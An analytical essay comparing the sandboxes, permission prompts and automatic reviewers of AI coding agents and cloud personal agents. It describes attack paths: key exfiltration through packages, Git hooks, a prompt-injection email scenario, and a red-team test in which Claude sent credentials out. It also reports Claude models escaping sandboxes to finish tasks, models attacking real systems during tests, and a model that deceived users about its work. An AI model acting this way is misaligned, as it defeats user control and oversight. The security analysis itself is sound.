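| Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock, or bubblewrap as a fallback | A container |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2 | Its own sandbox, or WSL2 | Only inside WSL2 | Low integrity |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project folder |
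| Network | No sites until approved | Off | Nearly 100 listed addresses | Open, in the default Mac profile |
| What leads to an approval prompt | A new site, or a retry outside the sandbox | Writing outside the project, or using the network | The agent insists on something the automatic reviewer blocked | A command needs more access |

Seatbelt is the macOS system that enforces sandbox rules, and Apple's App Sandbox also uses it. A coding agent's maker writes its own Seatbelt rules, so it can let commands write to one project folder without waiting for Apple to add a permission. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that restricts access to files. WSL2 runs Linux inside Windows. The containers in the table are isolated environments with their own files, made with tools such as Docker.

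The prompts in the Claude Code column appear when the sandbox is on and the user has chosen to approve actions by hand. On most plans, an automatic reviewer now makes these decisions. Codex recommends a stricter, read-only mode for folders without version control, where a programmer can't easily undo the agent's changes.

All four sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, commands can read most of the disk, including the programmer's SSH keys. Claude Code's sandbox covers only the shell commands that the agent runs. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start because required software is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands outside the sandbox.

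According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to people with personal accounts on 18 June 2026 and directed them to a newer product, Antigravity.

### Fixing a test, installing a package and pushing the result

Suppose a programmer on a Mac asks an agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project, install a missing package with npm (the usual JavaScript package tool), and push the result to their company's Git server using their SSH key. The table shows where each product's sandbox should stop the agent, assuming the programmer has turned the sandbox on.

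| Step | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code and run the test | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Install the package | **Stops:** new site | **Stops:** network off | Continues | **Stops:** asks for more access |
| Record the change in Git | Continues | **Stops:** Git folder is read-only | Continues | Continues |
| Push over SSH | **Stops:** connection fails | **Stops:** network off | **Stops:** server not on the list | Continues |

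The first step usually works because the agent needs only the project folder. But some tests rely on other programs. Anthropic warns that Jest, a popular JavaScript test tool, can hang because the program it uses to watch for changed files doesn't work in the sandbox. By default, a test also can't connect to a database running elsewhere on the same computer.

Installing a package is riskier, because a package can run its own code during installation. Claude Code stops until someone approves npm's site, and Codex stops because the network is off. Cursor continues because its default list of allowed sites includes npm's. Google gives `npm install` as an example of a command that Gemini CLI may ask permission for in advance, even though the tool's default Mac profile leaves the network open.

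A malicious package could read the programmer's SSH key in any of these sandboxes. With Claude Code or Codex, it couldn't send the key anywhere unless the sandbox allowed access to a site. Cursor's list of allowed sites includes GitHub and large cloud storage services where anyone can open an account, so the package would have more places to send the key. Anthropic warns its users that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let data out.

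To record the change, the agent has to write to the project's `.git` folder. That folder can also hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically when the programmer takes certain actions, such as recording a change. An attacker could add a hook and wait for the programmer to trigger it outside the sandbox, much as Inkscape's Flatpak could add commands to the terminal's start-up file. Codex makes the whole folder read-only. Claude Code and Cursor protect the hooks and settings inside it, so the agent can still record ordinary changes.

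When Claude Code runs in its sandbox on a Mac, Git can't push over SSH even after the programmer approves the server, because Claude Code sends all network traffic through a filter that Git's SSH connection can't log in to. On Linux, the push works after approval. A Mac user can set Git to use a web address and an access token instead of SSH, or let Git's network commands run outside the sandbox, where they can reach any server.

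### SourceTree's obstacles in 2026

Under Apple's sandbox in early 2012, SourceTree couldn't keep track of users' repositories between restarts. Coding agents mostly avoid this problem because programmers start them in a project folder, where the sandbox allows writing. SourceTree also couldn't find SSH keys or Git settings in the home folder. An agent's commands can find them, but only because the agent's makers gave up the protection that Apple's sandbox provided for those files.

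Another of SourceTree's problems persists in Claude Code's sandbox, which blocks Apple events, so commands that open a Mac program or control one with a script fail. The user can allow these events, but Anthropic warns that this "removes code-execution isolation", the same danger that Krstić described in 2011.

Sandboxed agents also have trouble using other programming tools. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most programs that connect to databases. On a Mac, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may reject secure connections. A programmer using an agent can run a single command outside the sandbox, whereas SourceTree's developer had to wait for Apple to fix problems like these or ask a reviewer for an exception.

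Apple's sandbox can still prevent Mac App Store programs from running coding agents. The developer of CodeFrog reported in *Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps have full disk access* that the store build couldn't run Auggie, a command-line agent, or other command-line tools installed on the Mac, although test builds could. This is probably because the agent inherits CodeFrog's sandbox, which would leave it little access to the programmer's projects and tools. Code editors sold outside the store don't have this problem.

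### Fewer prompts as a selling point

SourceTree already worked without permission dialogs, so Apple's sandbox could only add them. By contrast, Claude Code at launch could read files freely but asked permission before editing files, running most commands or using the network. A sandbox let Anthropic remove many of those prompts, because a command that can write only to the project folder and contact only approved sites can do less damage.

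Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented the sandbox as a way to increase security and reduce interruptions. Its Japanese translation, *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), reports that prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) repeats the figure without giving the number of people or sessions behind it.

The 84% figure is a drop in prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic's employees may also be better than most customers at setting up the sandbox, or work on projects that suit it, so their prompts could have fallen further than other people's.

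Cursor's figure is smaller, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt, and the two products' permission prompts covered different actions to begin with.

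OpenAI makes the same case for Codex, saying the sandbox reduces approval fatigue and makes it easier to let the agent work independently. OpenAI also built a sandbox for Windows, though no app store required it to. Before that, Codex users on Windows had to choose between giving the agent too much access and restricting it severely, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*.

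These companies have an interest in showing that their sandboxes save time, and they produced the numbers themselves, but the basic argument is sound. A sandbox may let an agent safely finish a job overnight instead of waiting until morning for approval. Developers of ordinary Mac utilities could not offer customers a comparable benefit from sandboxing.

### How carefully people review an agent's commands

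Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. As with Vista's 89%, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they do object when asked about the work itself.

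Anthropic also tested how often people approve a harmful request, which Microsoft's figures did not cover. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

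The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. But it also found that testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain that drop, since the stakes were no lower later in the session.

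If people lose attention with each prompt they see, a sandbox may help them pay attention to the prompts that remain. With 84% fewer prompts, a programmer would do about six times as much work before reaching the fiftieth prompt. Nobody in the study used a sandbox to reduce the number of prompts, so combining the two results this way is a guess.

Experienced users often stop reviewing each action. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Anthropic says experienced users do so roughly twice as often. The data covers interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic cautions in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that the default settings required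 approval for every action. Some of the increase may come from people changing a default they never liked.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may be supervising it differently, which would make automatic approval less careless than it sounds. But they have to notice a problem before they can interrupt, and that gets harder when the agent runs long commands or several agents work at once.

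### Modes without prompts and rules that allow almost anything

Users can also avoid permission prompts without a sandbox. Claude Code's bypass mode turns off nearly all of them, and by mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in it. If the user has turned on the sandbox, it still applies in this mode, but it doesn't restrict much. By default, commands can contact any site that the user hasn't blocked, and a command that fails inside the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt.

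Some of those sessions probably ran inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Anthropic publishes a container setup for running Claude Code unattended. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how many agents had full access to somebody's computer.

Codex's full-access mode turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. Codex also has a setting that turns off only the prompts, so the agent has to work within the sandbox or report that it couldn't finish. Cursor's "Run Everything" mode runs commands with no prompts, sandbox or automatic review.

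Many people keep the prompts but write rules that make them rare. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing certain shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of users did. Rules this broad are comparable to giving a sandboxed desktop application access to the whole home folder.

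Rules like these can also weaken Claude Code's sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside. A rule that allows `curl`, a tool for transferring data over the internet, also approves this second attempt, even though the user may have meant only to avoid a prompt for sandboxed commands.

When a command fails, Gemini CLI shows which folders or network access the command needs, and approval widens the sandbox for that run only. The agent in Zed, a code editor, also has to give a reason for each request. Narrow approvals limit the damage from a bad decision, but the user still has to judge whether the reason makes sense.

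Agents that are good at finding ways to finish a task may create more of these requests or avoid the sandbox. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, whereas an ordinary Mac program would just show an error when the sandbox blocked it.

### Defaults that have changed

Cursor loosened its sandbox after launch. When Cursor announced version 2.0 in *Agent Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands had no network access unless the user changed a setting. The current default allows access to nearly 100 addresses, mostly for package downloads and programming tools. This avoids a prompt when installing packages, one of the most common tasks in programming, but somewhat weakens protection against data theft.

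In October 2026 Cursor also added a stricter option that asks before the agent reads files outside the project. It better suits users worried about their SSH keys, which the agent can still read by default. OpenAI makes a similar compromise internally. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's staff must keep Codex in a sandbox, but the example settings let it write to a whole folder of development projects. A hijacked agent working on one project could damage the others.

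Zed turned its agent's sandbox on by default. The sandbox blocks network requests and writing outside the project, and Zed argues that this is the best available way to constrain an agent for now. The default can be fairly strict because the agent can ask for more access when it needs it.

Google left Antigravity's sandbox off by default when it introduced the feature, but said this might change. The blogger DeepakNess welcomed the sandbox and turned it on, then called it "annoying as hell" because it kept asking him to run a command in his terminal. His experience may not be typical, but it shows how quickly a sandbox can lose the appeal of fewer prompts if it causes prompts of its own.

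Anthropic loosened the isolation of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to make it more reliable. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent runs stayed inside. It also moved out some add-on tools, partly because they had to work with other programs on the computer. Chrome similarly confines the risky part of the browser.

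### Automatic review instead of a sandbox

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that could cause harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or outside the user's request. The agent then usually tries another approach. Claude Code's sandbox remained off by default.

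This weakens the hope that convenience will lead people to use sandboxes. Auto mode also removes most prompts, and the user doesn't have to work out why Docker or SSH has stopped working. In March, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. When a product offers an easier way to avoid prompts, security is again the main reason to use the sandbox.

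Anthropic also changed its position on using auto mode without isolation. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments, but five months later most individual users got auto mode by default without an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* still advises that isolation matters most when the agent runs unattended or with fewer prompts.

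The company's evidence supports the change for people who would otherwise approve every prompt without checking it. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because the sessions had already been flagged, these aren't rates for ordinary use, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

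Auto mode is also stricter than manual approval in one respect. It does not apply the user's broadest permission rules, so a rule allowing any Python program no longer lets the agent skip review.

Codex and Cursor combine automatic review with a sandbox. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review, but the sandbox limits what they can do. The reviewer checks requests for more access, and a mistaken approval can still give a command access beyond the sandbox's limits. Claude Code users can set up a similar combination, though they have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

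Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its automatic reviewer and OpenAI's against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Codex's full-access mode. But only 0.09% of attempts worked against the Claude models in bypass mode, so most of the difference between the companies probably came from the models. The test used a browser connection that a sandbox for shell commands may not restrict, so the results don't show whether a reviewer is a good substitute for a sandbox.

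In another Anthropic exercise, in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included reading the employee's cloud login details and sending them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a reviewer checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would reliably stop this attack. If the employee had turned on Claude Code's sandbox, it would by default have let the agent read the login details, but it would have blocked the upload until someone approved the server.

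## Personal agents that use a person's accounts and computer

A file sandbox does little to limit a personal agent, because the agent works mainly through its user's accounts. It may answer their email, book a table or pay a bill without opening any files on their computer. A sandbox can do more to limit coding agents, which work mainly on files, because an operating system can restrict which files a program reaches.

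### What Muse, Dots and OpenClaw can reach

Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user gets a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser that Muse uses to fill in forms, book travel and shop. Users can also connect their email and other accounts. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that users can connect cars and home systems too, and that Muse can write its own connector for a service that Meta hasn't covered.

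Three weeks later, OpenAI launched Dots, which gives each user an agent, called a dot, with its own cloud computer. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot could use more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on its owner's laptop. A dot starts with much less access. In Voorhees (2026), *OpenAI’s Dots*, an early user describes a dot that had only its own computer at first and asked for more access as his tasks required. He found the requests natural and not annoying.

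| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | A cloud computer, and the user's own computer if they allow it |
| What it can use | Websites and connected accounts, such as email | Websites and connected apps, plus files and programs on a connected computer |
| How users grant access | They connect each service and choose, for example, whether Muse can only read mail or also send it | They connect apps to ChatGPT and allow the dot to use them |
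| What needs approval | Sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying something | Purchases, and other actions depending on the user's settings and an automatic review |
| Lowest price in December 2026 | Free | $20 a month, as part of ChatGPT Plus |

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. No company operates it for them, so its limits depend on how each user sets it up.

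Meta designed Muse assuming that an attacker might take control of the agent. Muse runs in a container inside a virtual machine. The user's passwords stay outside the container, and the agent can use them without seeing them. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

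Dots have a similar check, called auto-review, for actions that could affect an account or share information. Users can add their own instructions, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. When a dot has no task and is looking for ways to help, it can read from connected apps but can't change anything in them.

### What the virtual machine protects

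Running an agent on a virtual machine in the cloud separates it from other customers' agents and from the files on its user's disk, unless the user connects that disk. But the agent can still send an embarrassing email or delete a year of messages without leaving the virtual machine, because the user has given it access to the account.

The isolation also protects the company that runs the agent. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta and OpenAI run agents for strangers on company machines, so they would need strong isolation even if no customer asked for it. The developer of a Mac utility did not have this reason to adopt a sandbox.

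An agent can do damage with access its user gave it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reported that she had to scramble to stop it from deleting her inbox, which she called a "rookie mistake". Axios identifies the agent as OpenClaw but describes the loss as files on her Mac. A requirement to ask before deleting anything would have helped her more than a virtual machine.

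Account permissions are often coarse. Gmail's read-only permission, for example, covers every message in the mailbox. Agent makers add their own settings on top. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four that users may see for a connected app:

- "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything
- "Allow read actions", under which it asks only before making changes
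- "Allow low-risk actions", under which riskier ones may need confirmation or fail
- "Allow all actions", which removes the additional approval prompts and which OpenAI says carries elevated risk

OpenAI doesn't offer the last option in its standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app. These settings control what kind of action ChatGPT can take and when it asks, but they don't restrict it to particular messages.

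### Finding one invoice in a mailbox

Suppose Maya's mailbox holds 40,000 messages, and she asks an agent to find last March's plumbing invoice and send it to her accountant.

1. Maya connects her mailbox and allows the agent to read it. She has one message in mind, but the permission covers all 40,000.
2. The agent searches for "plumber invoice" and opens the dozen messages that match.
3. One of them is from a stranger, who has hidden instructions in it telling the agent to find a bank statement and type the details into a web page.
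4. If the agent obeys, the read-only permission doesn't stop it. The attacker needs only to read Maya's mail, and the agent can send the details out through its browser. Sentinel or auto-review then has to notice the problem.
5. If the agent ignores the stranger, it finds the invoice and asks Maya to approve the email to her accountant.

Maya's approval in the last step protects her against sending the wrong attachment, but the theft would have happened before she saw a prompt. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduces the danger of prompt injection with a similar example, an email assistant that reads messages from many senders and can send replies. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run automatically whenever a matching Gmail message arrives, so a stranger may be able to start one by sending an email.

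A mailbox can also give access to accounts that Maya never connected to her agent. Many websites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an attacker who controls an agent with a browser and access to her mail could request a reset and open the link. A Linux program with home-folder access can get around its sandbox in a similar way, through the terminal start-up file.

Maya can reduce the risk. Axios reports that Muse's permissions can cover a single task or a limited period, so the agent could lose access once it has found the invoice. It could probably still read the whole mailbox until then. In ChatGPT, tightening an app's permissions doesn't disconnect the account, so she would have to disconnect it separately.

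OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address. Users will be able to forward it a thread they want help with (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Forwarding would work much like a powerbox, because it would show the dot which messages to use without giving it access to the rest of the mailbox. But Maya would have to find the invoice first, which is the job she wanted the agent to do.

An agent couldn't do some of its most useful work if the user had to pick out what it could see. Riley describes an early tester of Dots who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. He couldn't have picked out the relevant messages because he didn't know anything was missing. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises similar help with an unexpected rise in an internet bill or a price cut on a television the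 user has just bought. To notice such things, an agent needs continuing access to a lot of information, so its maker has a better reason to ask for broad access than the packager of a game that never opens the user's documents.

### How far competition explains the access

Meta and OpenAI are competing for users. Meta's Muse reached the top of Apple's free app chart before OpenAI's Dots launched, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). In October, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

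Many of those people may rarely use it. Citing internal data gathered within weeks of the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, and a little over 4 million used it in some way. The account figure also doesn't show how many users connected a mailbox or a payment method.

Dots originally required ChatGPT Pro for personal accounts, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI included Dots in the $20 plan. This may have been a move against Meta, as Forlini (2026) presented it in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, and more efficient models may also have made it possible, as OpenAI said. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier blamed the limited launch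 partly on the computing power Dots needed.

The evidence that competition has widened the agents' access is weaker. Muse launched with a way to pay and a promise of support for the password manager 1Password. By December, Dots could also make purchases with approval and sign in to websites through 1Password. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* shows that OpenAI was watching its rivals, including SpaceX's agent, Grok Bot. OpenAI may have added this access to match Meta, but that is only an inference, because any company building a shopping agent would want it to log in and pay.

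Users compare what the agents can reach. Voorhees complained that his dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and that he had to authorise each Mac from that Mac itself. He wanted dots to be able to join a private network of his devices through Tailscale, as Muse can. This would save him trouble, but it could let a hijacked dot reach several computers.

Meta also has a financial reason to encourage broad access. It plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so it would earn that cut only from users who let Muse buy things. Mark Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

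The companies also compete on safety, which Mac developers rarely did with the sandbox. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* called security the "bigger pitch" for Muse. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who can attack a single user through prompt injection. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Dots with an older model less than a day after holding back a newer one over safety concerns. The newer model had regularly deceived users about what it had done. People are probably more careful with an agent that reads their mail than with a window manager, though few can check its maker's promises.

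Approval prompts are harder to use as a selling point. Meta's executives told Axios that asking about every small action could lead people to approve requests by reflex, so Muse lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks continue. Grok Bot works similarly. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that most actions run without a prompt, but deleting data or accepting legal terms needs approval. These choices alone don't show whether the companies cared more about careful approvals or convenience.

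### Protection on the user's own computer

Windows and macOS can do little about an agent that works only in the cloud. They matter more for OpenClaw, or for a dot that its owner has connected to a laptop.

In October 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of accounts for agents in Windows 11. An agent works under its own account in a separate desktop session, called an agent workspace, and in the preview it could reach only certain personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads. Windows can therefore treat the agent as a second user and keep it out of the first user's files, as Unix has long done for people who share a computer.

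Agent developers don't have to use this system. An agent can still run as an ordinary Windows program with all of the user's permissions, and Microsoft's planned consent prompts don't yet cover files.

On a Mac, an agent faces the same permission prompts as other programs, and Apple's planned changes to Full Disk Access may limit it further. The operating system can do little once an agent is signed in to a website, because the website registers the agent's actions only as activity on the user's account.

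### What employers can control

Companies that pay for ChatGPT get controls that ordinary users don't. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how administrators decide which connected apps employees can use. Employees in a managed workspace can't choose "Always allow" to stop future prompts for the approvals described in OpenAI's guide to app permissions.

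Employers can also limit what ChatGPT reads. OpenAI's *All collections* lists a control that excludes Outlook emails with selected sensitivity labels. If Maya searched a work mailbox for her invoice, her employer could exclude confidential payroll messages, provided somebody had labelled them correctly. Permissions can therefore cover less than a whole mailbox. But OpenAI warns that limits on an app's direct actions may not cover information already copied through syncing.

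Giving the agent a separate account would solve the problem more completely. OpenAI has previewed specialist dots, which are agents that an employer sets up for one job, such as processing invoices. Each dot has its own identity and credentials, so the employer could give it a mailbox that receives only invoices. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage these agents through Microsoft's Agent 365 system.

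Microsoft reached a similar conclusion with an agent that looks after cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) explains that permanent credentials kept the agent independent but increased the risk, while human review made it safer but less independent. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the system that runs it.

Employers still have to pay attention to these controls. OpenAI turns Dots on by default for Enterprise customers, though Ortiz gives the start date as 13 January, after a free trial. If an administrator does nothing, the company may end up with more agents than it intended.

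### Incidents during tests and the European response

The incidents that have drawn the most attention from regulators didn't involve consumer products. Anthropic's September 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

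The incidents show that isolation can fail through a simple mistake, and that an agent may continue when it has reason to stop. Because those models were supposed to be attacking something, the incidents don't show how often a shopping agent would do harm.

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing because it exempts research. The inquiries may therefore not lead to a rule for personal agents, but they give both companies a reason to document how they isolate such agents.

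People in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland had to wait until December for Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, because regulatory approvals took extra time, according to Ortiz. She doesn't say which approvals OpenAI needed or whether it changed the product to get them.

### Who could impose a rule

Apple was able to enforce its sandbox in 2012 because it reviewed every program in the Mac App Store. It could also set conditions for the Muse and ChatGPT apps on the iPhone, but these apps only connect users to an agent that runs elsewhere. Muse is also available through its website, so users could keep using the same agent without the app.

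The companies that provide the accounts have more control. Google could offer a permission that covers only messages from one sender, and refuse agents that ask for more. Other services can ban agents altogether. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use agents.

Agents can sometimes get around such rules by using a website as a person would. When a user lets an agent sign in with their password, the service has to detect that the visitor isn't human. If it does, the user loses the account, while the agent's maker may lose nothing. Google and Microsoft also sell AI agents, so rivals would watch closely for exemptions like those Apple gave its own programs in the Mac App Store.

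A government could apply one rule to every company that sells agents in its market. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission could now restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the market and fine their providers. These powers would give Meta and OpenAI a strong reason to comply, since neither could avoid the rule by distributing its agent through its own website instead of an app store.

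It would be much harder to apply the same rule to OpenClaw, because people can copy and change open-source software. Users who found Muse or Dots too restrictive could switch to OpenClaw, much as SourceTree's users could download the version on Atlassian's site. They would have to set up the agent themselves and would lose conveniences such as the purchase protection on Muse's payments. That would probably put off most people who chose Muse because it needs no technical experience. Those who did switch would still depend on their email provider, which could limit what OpenClaw reads through the provider's official connection even though no company controls the agent itself.
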